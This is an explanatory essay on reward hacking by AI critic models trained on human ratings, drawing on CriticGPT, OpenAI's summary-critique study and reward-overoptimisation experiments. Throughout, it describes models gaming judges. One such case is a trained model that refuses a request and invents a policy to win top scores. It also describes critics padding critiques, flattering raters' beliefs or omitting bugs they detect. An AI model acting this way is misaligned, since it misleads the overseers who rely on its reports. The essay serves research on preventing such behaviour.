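# Reward hacking by AI critics trained on human ratings of their critiques

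## What a critic model is and how rating its critiques can go wrong

A critic model is a language model that reads an answer to a question and writes a critique pointing out the answer's mistakes. Another language model usually wrote the answer, which is often computer code. AI companies use critics to help raters, the people they pay to score or compare answers. Companies train the next assistant on these ratings, so a rater who overlooks a bug ends up rewarding it. Companies can also train the critic on ratings, by asking people which of its critiques they prefer. This makes the critic better at writing critiques that people prefer, but people can prefer a critique that is wrong or that leaves out the bug that matters.

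Raters need more help as models improve. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that as ChatGPT became more accurate, its mistakes became subtler and harder for the people comparing its responses to spot. Code is especially hard to check because a program can look tidy and still fail on an input that nobody thought to try. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025), a systematic literature review, concludes that models have become better at producing working code but still leave defects where the code demands complex reasoning.

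CriticGPT, the critic described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4. It was given a question and an answer, and it wrote a few comments, each attached to a quoted passage of the answer. In the paper's example, the question asked for a Python function that opens a file only if the file is inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's answer tested whether the file's full path started with those characters. CriticGPT quoted that line and commented that the test was insecure, because a user could get past it with a similarly named directory, such as "/safedir_old", or with a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location. It also recommended a safer test.

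That is a good comment, and most programmers could confirm it within a minute, though they might have missed the problem on their own. Critics rest on the hope that checking a reported bug is much easier than finding one, which is not always true. McAleese and colleagues warn that raters may struggle to check obscure claims and to notice important issues that a critique misses.

Those two difficulties correspond to two measures of a critique. Precision is the share of its comments that are true, and recall is the share of the real bugs that it mentions. Suppose the code has four bugs and a critique makes five comments, three of which are true and describe different bugs. Its precision is 60% and its recall is 75%. A patient rater can estimate precision by checking each comment. Recall is harder to estimate because the rater has to know about bugs the critique doesn't mention, and a rater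 who already knew all the bugs would have little need for a critic.

### From ratings to a trained critic

The standard way to train a model on people's preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which can also be used to train a critic. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three stages: getting a language model that can follow instructions, collecting preferences and fitting a reward model to them, then optimising the language model against that reward model.

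The developers start with a model that can already write a passable critique. They give it a question and an answer and sample several critiques, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. Raters then read the critiques side by side and say which are better. Developers like comparisons because people score more consistently within one comparison than across separate sittings.

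Reinforcement learning needs scores for far more critiques than people can read, so the developers fit a reward model, a second network that takes in the question, the answer and a critique and returns a single number, r. The usual recipe, which *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) sets out, goes back to a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers critique A to critique B:

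P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. To fit the reward model, the developers adjust the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs.

That formula has no term for whether a critique is true. If raters prefer a critique containing an invented bug because they did not realise the bug was invented, the fitting procedure counts their choice as evidence that such critiques are better. If they make this mistake often enough, the reward model will reproduce it on code that no rater has seen.

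In the last stage the critic writes new critiques, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of critique more probable. The developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so the quantity they maximise is

average of r(critique) − β × KL(trained critic ‖ starting model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. To estimate it, one samples critiques from the trained critic, takes the logarithm of how many times more probable each is than under the starting model, and averages the results. The average is zero if nothing has changed, and β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the starting model. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use such a penalty as of 2026.

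*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model learns from samples of the starting model's output, so the penalty is meant to keep the reward model's scores accurate by keeping the trained model close to that output. This also limits how much the trained model can learn. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge, because it limits the damage a wrong reward can do without correcting the reward. CriticGPT's training followed the same general pipeline, except that contractors first planted bugs in the code.

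### When the score rises and the quality falls

Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting errors in how the reward is assigned, while the quality the developers wanted stops improving or declines. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases with a flawed reward signal from cases with a flawed environment, such as a video game with a glitch, but describes the boundary as fuzzy. A critic that pleases mistaken raters has a flawed reward signal. It breaks no rule of its training, because the raters' scores favour what it does.

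*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It calls a proxy reward, the stand-in used in training, "unhackable" if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. When the model can adopt any behaviour, including random mixtures of behaviours, two reward functions that rank behaviours differently can meet this condition only if one of them rates all behaviours equally. Hacking is therefore possible with practically any imperfect reward, and experiments are needed to find out how soon it happens and how bad it gets.

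Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring true quality with human raters would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores "gold". This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised language models against the proxies while tracking both the proxy and gold scores.

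The proxy score went up and kept going up. The gold score rose along with it at first, flattened, and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy (this β has nothing to do with the penalty weight above). Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). Beyond that point, more training makes the answers worse, and by the formula they are back at their starting quality at about 2.7 times the peak's distance. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A KL penalty did no more than early stopping would have done, although Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

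Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy score equals the true (gold) score plus independent noise, then under fairly mild assumptions about that noise, optimising the proxy still raises the gold score, though by less than the proxy rises. The gold score falls only if the noise breaks those assumptions or the errors depend on the answer being scored. For a critic, this suggests that raters' random slips are less dangerous than a consistent blind spot, such as trusting any comment that mentions memory safety, because training can teach the critic to exploit it.

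*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that overoptimisation comes mainly from reward errors among the highest-scored answers. In its calculations, a reward that ranked only the top tenth of responses correctly still led to nearly optimal results after moderate optimisation, whereas a reward that was wrong at the top looked acceptable early and collapsed later. This is a problem for rating critiques, because it is among the top critiques that raters must tell the excellent ones from those that only look excellent. Training directly on the preferences, without a reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier researchers found that performance rises and then falls there too.

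Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models, which are now very old. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the same design to test whether judges that can reason hold up better, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate its scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. Each judge then supplied the reward for training small language models to answer general requests.

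Training with the non-reasoning judges produced the same curve as before. Most of the trained models reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b peaked and then dropped severely. A bigger judge raised the peak and delayed the drop, but no size prevented it. The team also tried a KL penalty at four strengths and written scoring guidelines from the gold standard, but neither prevented the drop.

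With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept climbing, but the outputs did not justify it. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, one trained model refused, added a line marking the end of its response, praised the refusal as correct, and then made up a platform policy that forbade essays. gpt-oss-120b gave this a 9, although it had been instructed to watch for text crafted to win a high score. The team inspected 100 outputs of that model and found the same strategy throughout. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a different judge with a different prompt, which preferred the model's creative writing to that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

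A test on a fixed set of answers would not have predicted these results. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge with guidelines agreed with the gold standard slightly better than the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge (89.7 against 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement), yet training against them had opposite effects. Adding a second evaluator is not a reliable safeguard either, because its approval can rise with the first one's while the answers become worthless. This experiment and the 2022 one give reason to doubt that a rising score is evidence of usefulness. Neither involved training critics or using human raters, so they don't show how quickly a critic's ratings would diverge from its usefulness.

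### What raters might end up rewarding

Any gap between a critic's score and the quality of its critiques would have to show up in which comments it writes and which it leaves out. The fear is that the critic would pad its critiques, agree too readily, or not mention flaws.

Padding a critique means adding claims that sound plausible. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims are more likely to catch a bug, so a rater who values thoroughness has good reason to like long critiques. But longer critiques were also more likely to contain hallucinated bugs, which do not exist, and nitpicks, which are true but too minor to help. The team could not say which balance between catching bugs and avoiding false alarms would be best for training an assistant.

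Whether padding a critique raises its rating depends on how many of the extra claims the rater checks, and checking is laborious even for experts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists rate reviews, some of them written by AI, of papers from the Nature family of journals. One scientist thought that an AI reviewer's claim about a paper's code seemed correct, but admitted to not having gone through all of the code. Another checked a claim by giving it to Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Two remarks are too few to establish how common this is, but they show how a claim can get a good rating without the rater having established that it is true.

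For a critic model, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) means agreeing with what the rater expects. Lambert notes that preference data can reinforce sycophancy when raters give too much weight to supportiveness or confidence and too little to accuracy. A rater who suspects a bug in the loop on line 12 will readily accept a comment about that loop. One who thinks the code is fine may welcome a critique with two small suggestions and a friendly verdict. In both cases the critique is rated well because it matches what the rater already believed, and it tells the rater nothing new.

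Omission here means leaving out a real and serious problem whose absence the rater would not notice. It is the hardest of the three to see because the evidence for it is in the code, not the critique. A critic that never detected a bug can produce the same text as one that training has taught to drop hard-to-prove bugs. The final verdict is also a poor guide to what a critic noticed. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), AI reviewers examined plausible but wrong patches (proposed code changes). Anthropic's Haiku model, at its high effort setting, accepted 28 wrong patches, and 16 of those reviews named the defect. The model may have judged that the broken behaviour was not required, but the study did not settle this. Anyone counting omissions therefore has to read the comments as well as the verdicts.

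An alternative to relying on a rater's impression is to measure how the critique changes the code. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer should be judged by whether the final program is more correct than the draft, and it counts the reviewer's fixes separately from the bugs it introduces. This requires a way to check correctness, such as a set of tests, and raters are most needed where no such check exists.

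### An invented example

Padding and silence can both raise a critic's score under the same raters, as a made-up example shows. Suppose raters score each comment separately, though real raters mostly judge whole critiques. The critic gains 1 point for a comment the rater accepts and loses 2 for a false comment the rater catches.

The critic has a possible comment that is true with probability 0.3. Raters accept it if it is true, but they catch only 20% of false comments. On average, adding it earns

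0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2) = 0.58

So training will favour a comment that is false more often than not. If raters caught every false comment, it would lose 1.1 points on average, and it would break even if they caught about 48% of them. If the comment fits what raters already suspect, and they therefore catch only 5% of the false ones, it earns about 0.9 points on average.

Now take a bug that is real but subtle, so subtle that raters wrongly call it fake 40% of the time and fine the critic 2 points for it. Reporting it earns

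0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2

Suppose that raters notice the critic's silence about the bug only 10% of the time, and take off 1 point when they do. Silence then earns −0.1 on average, which is slightly better than the score for reporting a real bug. Reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring behavior more frequent, even when the difference is small, so it pushes the critic toward staying quiet even if the critic has no intention to deceive.

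A larger penalty for false comments discourages padding, but it also discourages reports of real bugs that are subtle. If raters catch 20% of false comments, the penalty must exceed about 6 points before a padded comment lowers the critic's average score. With a penalty of 7, the padded comment loses 0.12 points on average, but reporting the subtle bug scores −2.2, compared with −0.1 for staying silent. Unless raters can tell more reliably which bugs are real, changing the penalty reduces one problem only by worsening the other.

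## OpenAI's 2022 summary critics: does the model say everything it notices?

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, ran the first large study of critics meant to help raters. These critics commented on summaries instead of code, and they learned by imitating human-written critiques. Because this training did not reward them for pleasing raters, the study gives a baseline for how much a critic leaves out before training on ratings.

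### How the critics learned

Each task started with a passage, usually a short story, a Wikipedia page or a news article, and a question about one aspect of it. A model answered with a summary of up to a paragraph. One question asked for the setting of a story about an unusually quiet king. The summary placed it in a medieval kingdom, and a critique objected that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. (The king was Steve, from Minecraft.)

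OpenAI's contractors wrote critiques of summaries like this one, and the team fine-tuned language models in the style of GPT-3 to reproduce them. The training set held about 15,000 critique examples for this task. Raters then read critiques that the model had written and marked whether each was valid and helpful. The model learned to predict those marks from about 42,000 examples. Its helpfulness score for a critique is

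P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

where P(Yes) and P(No) are the probabilities that it gives to the two possible answers when asked whether the critique is helpful. This is much like the score from a reward model. The team used it to rank critiques and, in some tests, to judge the summaries themselves, but never as a reward for training the critic.

The model also learned to act as a "discriminator", predicting whether a summary had any flaw. Saunders and colleagues deliberately trained one network on all these tasks, so whatever allows it to detect a flaw should also be available when it writes a critique.

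### What the critiques did for raters

In the main experiment, raters had to write as many different critiques of a summary as they could. Half worked alone. The others saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by helpfulness score, and could adopt any with a click. Each question came with three summaries: one from the model, an honest one written by a person, and one in which the same person had planted a hard-to-spot flaw.

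Raters found about 50% more flaws when they could see the model's critiques. With this assistance, the share of model-written summaries they criticised rose from 54% to 78%, and the average score they gave fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Minor complaints increased the most, though raters also found more major and critical flaws. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted, so they may have been accepting whatever the model wrote.

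The team used the deliberately misleading summaries to test that suspicion, because the person who planted a flaw could say whether another rater had found it. Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time working alone and 45% of the time with the model's critiques, each give or take 5 points, so even with assistance they missed more than half. The people who planted the flaws also judged the raters' other critiques, and considered 73% of those written without assistance valid, compared with 71% of those written with it. Assistance raised the number of valid critiques per summary from 0.62 to 0.96.

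One of the paper's randomly chosen examples is a story in which soldiers take away the father of a girl called Yafa. In the misleading summary, they take her mother. The assisted rater adopted the critic's comment pointing this out and marked the error as critical, but still gave the summary 7 out of 7, presumably by mistake. The model's own summary said only that Yafa was afraid the soldiers would take her candy. For that summary, the assisted rater used the comment "The answer is incorrect," and had to supply the reason.

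That second comment reports that something is wrong without saying what. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), which tests whether AI judges recognise outdated documents, credits a judge with a catch only if it names the right document and gives the right reason. Under a rule like this, the comment on Yafa's candy would count as a miss, although the model had evidently noticed that the summary was bad.

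### Measuring the gap between detecting and stating

Saunders and colleagues wanted to know how often the model can tell that an answer is poor but can't point out the flaw to a person. The two abilities are hard to compare directly because one produces a number and the other produces text. So they used each ability to choose between answers, then compared how good the chosen answers were.

- **Generating:** take a single answer from the model, with no choosing.
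- **Discriminating:** sample N answers to the same question and keep the one that the discriminator considers least likely to be flawed.
- **Critiquing:** sample N answers, have the model write a critique of each, ask a person how valid and severe each critique is, and keep the answer whose critique is least damaging.

The main results use N = 2. One way to score the kept answer is to count how often raters prefer it to a random answer from the same model. Choosing blindly gives 50%, while choosing perfectly gives 1 − 1/(2N), or 75% for two answers, because half the time the random answer is the kept one, which counts as half a win, and half the time it is the worse one, which counts as a full win.

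Suppose one of two summaries says the soldiers took Yafa's mother, and the other correctly says they took her father. If the discriminator gives the first a higher chance of being flawed, it picks the correct summary. If the critique only points out that both summaries leave out the father's gloves, the person checking it has no reason to prefer either. The discriminator then does better than the critic, because the model detected a flaw that it left out of its critique.

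This method has two advantages over counting correct verdicts. With counting, a discriminator's accuracy on different models' answers is hard to compare, because larger models write fewer flawed summaries. Choosing between answers to the same question also keeps the discriminator from scoring well just by identifying which questions are hard.

### Where the gap appeared

On summaries, the discriminator did better than the critic by about the same margin from the smallest model to the largest. The team also tried four artificial tasks for which a program could check both answers and critiques. The discriminator again did better on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which one sets variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. Critiques picked out good answers better than the discriminator did on the other three tasks, which were adding two six-digit numbers, alphabetizing words,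 and answering multiple-choice questions about English texts from a set called RACE.

A negative gap seems odd, since pointing out a flaw ought to require detecting one. Saunders and colleagues attribute it to how they scored critiques. On the artificial tasks, the checking program stood in for a human who can easily verify a critique. A critic that is unsure about a sum can guess that the third digit should be a 7. The program rejects the guess if it is wrong, and the answer still counts as good, but a correct guess exposes a bad answer. The critic can therefore search for flaws with the help of a perfect checker, while the discriminator has to give a number without one. The team suspected that the gap would turn positive without this help, but did not test it.

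A negative gap is therefore weak evidence that a model reports everything it detects. The positive gap on summaries is harder to dismiss, because people checked those critiques too and the critic still did worse than the discriminator. Part of the gap came from taking only one critique per answer. When the model wrote eight critiques and a person reviewed all of them, or only the one with the highest helpfulness score, the choice of answers improved but still seemed worse than the discriminator's.

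The remaining knowledge may be something other than specific flaws that the critic left out. For instance, the discriminator might have learned to recognise the writing style of a contractor whose summaries tend to be bad. Other knowledge may be hard to put into words. Most people can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but would struggle to explain how. OpenAI's summary of the study, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), allows for both possibilities when it describes problems that the models "can't or don't articulate".

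### Why a gap would matter

In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan (2023) interviewed Leike, who co-wrote the study, about the measurement. Leike said that a large gap would be "very worrying" because people relying on the critic would miss many problems. A small gap would be somewhat reassuring. If one copy of a model hid malicious code in a program, a second copy used as the critic could presumably detect it, and a small gap suggests that it would also report it.

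The argument assumes that training a discriminator brings out whatever information the model has internally. Leike thought this likely because such training can adjust every weight in the network. In a deliberately unrealistic illustration, he supposed that a single neuron indicated whether code was bad. The number of labelled examples needed to find it would grow only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so a billion neurons would require about 30 examples. McAleese and colleagues later cast doubt on the assumption for code, finding that trained discriminators did not adequately measure the information a model has internally.

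Other researchers look for the same information with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that probes detect errors that the model's confidence misses, including types of error left out of the probes' training. But the study also refuted one of its hypotheses, that a probe signal persisting from one reasoning step to the next would predict failure, so a real signal inside the model can still be a poor guide to whether the final answer is wrong.

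Filan raised a different objection. If people can't tell good critiques from ones that only sound good, training might produce the second kind, and the discriminator might learn to detect things that only seem like problems. The gap could then be close to zero even though the critic and the discriminator were wrong in the same way. Leike called this a valid concern and wanted to measure it, for example by deliberately training a deceptive model and checking whether the critics exposed it. He also suggested having AI systems insert the flaws, because people can verify a flaw they are told about more easily than they can find one. This helps with planted flaws but doesn't give the same assurance about a model's natural mistakes.

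### Using helpfulness as evidence against an answer

The critiquing measurement needs a person to judge every critique. Saunders and colleagues also tried a version without human judgments. They counted a high predicted helpfulness score for a critique as evidence that the answer was bad, since a critic should have nothing useful to say about a good answer. This version did about as well, though the results were noisy.

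A further test used pairs of honest and misleading summaries. The model wrote N critiques of each summary, and the summary whose top critique had the higher helpfulness score was classed as the misleading one. Accuracy improved as N grew, but it never reached the discriminator's and appeared to level off below it.

The team suspected that the helpfulness model favoured nitpicks, and the paper's random samples partly support this. For one summary of a politician's views on human rights, the best-scoring critique, at 0.73, corrected "principals" to "principles". For a summary about a woman's family, several critiques that noted the omission of her children's names scored about 0.94 or 0.95. Raters had marked all of these critiques as helpful. The score predicts whether a rater will find a critique valid and helpful, so a spelling correction can score as well as a critique that exposes a false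 claim.

Suppose a developer trained a critic to maximise this score, which Saunders and colleagues did not do. In an invented example, the untrained critic's comment scores 0.3 on an accurate summary and 0.9 on a false one, which separates the two well. Training would teach the critic to find a high-scoring complaint about any summary. For the accurate one, it might point out a missing name or make a plausible false accusation, and score 0.88. Both summaries would then look bad, and small errors in the helpfulness model would decide which looked worse. A summariser trained on these scores would learn to spell correctly and list more names, with little pressure to get its facts right.

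Saunders and colleagues describe a related danger in an appendix they label highly speculative. If a model can write good answers but can't always explain what is wrong with worse ones, training on critiques will favour answers that look good to people but aren't. They found at most a hint of such over-optimisation. When they used the helpfulness and severity of critiques to choose among sampled answers, choosing from four worked better than choosing from two, but choosing from eight possibly worked worse than from four.

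Choosing among eight samples is much milder than reinforcement learning, which can change what the critic writes. Saunders and colleagues note that their critic learned by imitation, so it was unlikely to produce a critique that no rater would have written. They also found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own answers, even though those answers were harder to criticise. They did not know whether this would still hold if both the critic and the model it criticises were trained with reinforcement learning.

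The study therefore can't show whether training on ratings makes a critic leave out more of the flaws it notices. It found omissions in a critic that had never been rewarded for them. Omissions by a critic trained on ratings could likewise predate that training, so attributing them to the ratings would require measuring the same model before and after.

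## How CriticGPT was trained, and what kept its raters informed

The 2022 summary critics imitated critiques that people had written. CriticGPT, OpenAI's 2024 code critic, learned from ratings instead, so anything its raters failed to notice could shape what it wrote. McAleese and colleagues tried to reduce this risk. For much of the training data, the rater had inserted a serious bug into the code, and so knew about it before reading any critique.

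### Inserting the bugs

Nearly all the tasks came from the questions and answers that OpenAI collects to train ChatGPT. The team kept responses in which at least half the lines were Python and used only the largest block of code in each as the answer.

A contractor then edited the code to add a subtle bug, a step the team called tampering. In the paper's example, the original function returned a list of n separate empty lists. The contractor changed the returned value to `[[]] * n`, which looks tidier but repeats a single list n times, so adding an item to one adds it to all. Contractors also described each bug as if they had found it in code review, in this case explaining that the code creates several references to the same list.

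Contractors had to confirm that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three critiques. If the critic found the bug all three times, they made a trickier one. This rule made the bugs noticeably harder for both critics and the researchers to find, even though the team did not strictly enforce it. The team gave contractors a newer critic twice during data collection, so contractors designed many bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early CriticGPT.

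The rule mostly removes bugs that the critic almost always catches, and it keeps many that the critic catches only sometimes. If the critic catches a bug with probability p on each attempt, it misses the bug at least once in three attempts with probability 1 − p³. The rule therefore keeps the bug about 88% of the time if p is 0.5, and 27% of the time even if p is 0.9. Bugs that the critic catches only sometimes are useful for training because some of its attempts mention the bug and others don't, which gives raters a difference to reward.

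If the tampering had left an obvious trace, a critic might have learned to recognise tampered code instead of bugs. To check, the team trained classifiers to tell tampered code from untampered code. Small models did poorly and larger ones did steadily better, which makes an obvious trace unlikely.

### What the raters filled in

The contractor who inserted a bug then compared four critiques of the tampered code. Three came from models, and the fourth, which the team called the "gold critique", was the contractor's own description of the bug. Nobody told contractors where a critique came from, but they presumably recognised their own words.

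Raters scored each critique from 1 to 7 on six questions. On most of the questions, a 4 meant "I'm unsure". Some of the questions require much more knowledge to answer than others.

| Question (paraphrased) | What the rater needs to know |
|---|---|
| Did the critique point out the specified bug? | The inserted bug |
| Did it miss any clear and severe problem? | Every serious bug in the code |
| Does it contain at least one nitpick? | Which of its true complaints matter |
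| Does it contain at least one fake problem? | Whether each of its claims is true |
| How concise is it? | Only the critique itself |
| How good is it compared with the others? | All of this, and how to weigh it |

A "fake problem" is a hallucinated bug. Contractors who had inserted several bugs answered the first question separately for each. Contractors also explained their scores in writing. A more experienced reviewer checked a random selection of tasks, including 14% of the median contractor's work.

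Raters use the scales for nitpicks and fake problems to record how sure they are that a critique has at least one, not how many it has. A critique with one invented bug and one with four can both get a 7. Once a critique contains one fake problem, adding another doesn't worsen its score on that question, though the rater may still mark it down overall. Contractors were instructed to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided nitpicks.

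### Turning the rankings into a reward

The reward model learned to predict only the overall ranking. The other five answers affected the critic's training only through their effect on the rater's overall judgement.

Suppose critique A names the inserted bug in a clumsy paragraph and adds two nitpicks. Critique B misses the bug but is crisp and raises two plausible concerns. A contractor can correctly record that only A caught the bug and still rank B higher. The reward model then learns to score critiques like B higher. This ranking would be within the rules, because McAleese and colleagues defined the overall score as including style and general usefulness. They knew that style could inflate a critic's popularity, and for most of the project they mainly measured progress by how often the critic mentioned the inserted bug.

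Style could also have influenced the reward model through ratings of ordinary chat answers. The team trained it on all the critique comparisons plus as much of ChatGPT's ordinary preference data as the computing budget allowed, because this mixture worked best on held-out critique comparisons. If the people rating chat answers liked a confident tone or neat formatting, the reward model may have scored critiques with those features higher. The team did not report finding this.

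The team optimised the critic against the reward model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes better-than-expected outputs more probable while limiting how much each update can change the model. This stage used only tasks from the reward model's training set. The reward model had therefore already been trained on human ratings of other critiques of the same code, which should make its scores more reliable than on unfamiliar code.

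### Why one known bug changes the incentive

According to OpenAI's summary, the same contractors inserted bugs and rated critiques because they could easily tell when a critique caught the bug they had inserted. This matters because, in the invented scoring example used earlier, reporting a real but subtle bug earned slightly less on average than staying silent about it (−0.2 points against −0.1).

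Now suppose the rater inserted that bug. The rater will recognise a correct report of it, which earns 1 point, and will notice if the report is missing, which loses 1 point. Reporting the bug now scores 2 points more than not reporting it.

A padded comment elsewhere in the critique still earns 0.58 points, because knowing about a bug on line 5 doesn't help a rater judge a claimed bug on line 12. Inserting a bug therefore protects well against critiques that omit that bug, but does little against padding.

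Inserting bugs can also discourage the critic from omitting natural ones, if it can't tell the two apart. For example, a loop that stops one step too early can look the same whether a contractor or ChatGPT wrote it. If the critic is rewarded for reporting such mistakes when contractors insert them, it will learn to report them in general. But if contractors rarely insert a certain kind of bug, the critic gets little reward for reporting that kind, and the incentive to omit it remains. The protection therefore depends on how closely the inserted bugs resemble natural ones.

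### Evidence that the raters judged better

McAleese and colleagues had more than one contractor rate the same critiques, then measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Raters agreed significantly more on whether a critique mentioned the specified bug than on other attributes, such as nitpicks and missed problems. We would expect this if raters could check for the bug against a definite answer they had been given.

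The team also checked whether two contractors who had assessed the same pair of critiques preferred the same one, breaking ties at random. Contractors often disagreed about critiques of poorly rated ChatGPT code with no bug specified, but they agreed significantly more when the code came with an inserted bug and a description of it.

This second comparison changes the code as well as the information given to the rater. The inserted bugs were more severe on average than the natural bugs in the team's tests, and one severe flaw might make critiques easier to rank even without a description. Raters can also agree and both be wrong, for example if they both overvalue long critiques. The high agreement on the specified bug is more convincing, because raters could compare each critique with a written description.

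To test whether agreement among raters affected the critic, the team trained some critics only on ratings of unmodified code. These did far worse, both on inserted bugs and on natural bugs that earlier raters had caught in ChatGPT's answers. McAleese and colleagues suspect that disagreement among raters produced a worse reward model. They used GPT-4 to score this test and did not repeat it with people. If they left out the tampered code without replacing it, these critics also had fewer ratings to learn from, which could explain part of the drop. Still, the result on natural bugs suggests that critics trained on tampered code learned more than how to spot a contractor's edits.

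Even though contractors knew the bug, they typically rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did. They occasionally judged a model's critique to be more helpful or more comprehensive than their own. The bias toward their own critiques went into the rankings that trained the reward model, which may have learned to score critiques higher when they resembled a contractor's description of the bug. Those descriptions averaged about 126 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 310 for a model's critique of tampered code. Rewarding short critiques about a single bug would discourage padding, but it would also discourage the critic from mentioning a second real bug.

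### Bugs that nobody inserted

ChatGPT's code could already contain bugs before a contractor edited it. Raters have no description of these bugs, so they must work out whether a reported one is real, and they can mark a critique down for missing one only if they find it themselves.

Some of the training data had no inserted bug. McAleese and colleagues write that the large majority came from tampering, but dividing the token totals in their appendix by the average per answer suggests a more even split of about 7,300 tampered answers and 5,700 unmodified ones. On the unmodified answers, raters had no more protection against a misleading critique than in ordinary RLHF.

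Evaluating a critic runs into the same problem. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) measured how many known issues a later OpenAI code reviewer found with different amounts of computation. The test contained only issues that people had already identified, so if the reviewer used extra computation to raise a new one, someone had to check whether it was right.

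McAleese and colleagues concede that the inserted bugs were quite different from ChatGPT's natural errors. They also note that real bugs can be spread across many lines, a case they did not investigate. A contractor editing a short program is more likely to insert a bug that one comment can explain.

*RTLReviewBench* (2026), a later study by other researchers, compared natural and inserted bugs more directly by having twelve AI models review hardware designs written as code. Each design had one version with a natural bug, written by a language model, and another with an inserted bug, a mechanical change such as a swapped operator. The models missed 28 of 504 natural bugs and 9 of 504 inserted ones. One suggested explanation is that a swapped operator stands out, while a model's own bug sits inside code generated to look right.

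CriticGPT's contractors had to make bugs that a critic sometimes missed, so their bugs were probably harder to find than swapped operators, but a bug can be hard to find without being realistic. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026), one model inserted bugs and another learned to fix them. The reward favoured valid bugs of suitable difficulty but did nothing to keep them realistic. The fixer got better at fixing realistic bugs at first and later got worse, especially on bugs that people had made. The paper attributes this to the inserted bugs drifting towards peculiar edits that broke tests but looked unlike ordinary mistakes. CriticGPT's contractors faced a milder form of the same pressure, because the rule rewarded them for finding whatever the current critic overlooked.

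*BuggyMLE* (2026) reports a more favourable result for bugs inserted into machine-learning code. An expert judged 27 of 30 randomly chosen bugs plausible in real production code, so inserted bugs need not look artificial. But realistic bugs can still be inserted in the wrong proportions. If natural code has ten misread instructions for every faulty loop, and contractors mostly insert faulty loops, a critic can learn to neglect misread instructions.

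McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert the bugs instead. Leike argued in his interview with Filan that bugs inserted by AI would better represent what AI systems do. The results so far are mixed. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes mathematical errors that a model inserted on purpose, such as misunderstanding the absolute value or using the wrong price range, as simpler than the errors that usually arise in complex problems. *BugPilot* (2025) found that bugs AI agents introduced by accident during realistic development work were better training material than deliberate ones. A model trained on the accidental bugs to repair code did 2% better with half as many examples.

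Accidental bugs would give raters a more natural reference, but someone would first have to find and describe them, which tampering makes unnecessary. A test can show that a program fails without showing which line is responsible, so raters given a failing test would still have to decide whether the critique explains the failure correctly.

Training a model on inserted errors may not improve how it handles real ones, even if the two are similar. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted artificial mistakes into chains of reasoning and trained models to recognise and correct them. The models did not become significantly better at correcting their own mistakes, even when the artificial mistakes covered the real ones well. Wu and colleagues trained by imitation on reasoning tasks, so their result does not predict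 how CriticGPT would do.

A description of an inserted bug can also be wrong. Before *RTLReviewBench* audited its simulations, most models appeared to miss 30–50% of one set of bugs, but all of these misses came from three faulty test items. A contractor could likewise insert a "bug" that does no harm, then penalise critiques for leaving it out. When Filan pressed Leike on how anyone could be sure that a flawed version was really worse, Leike withdrew the term "ground truth" and said only that one could become very confident.

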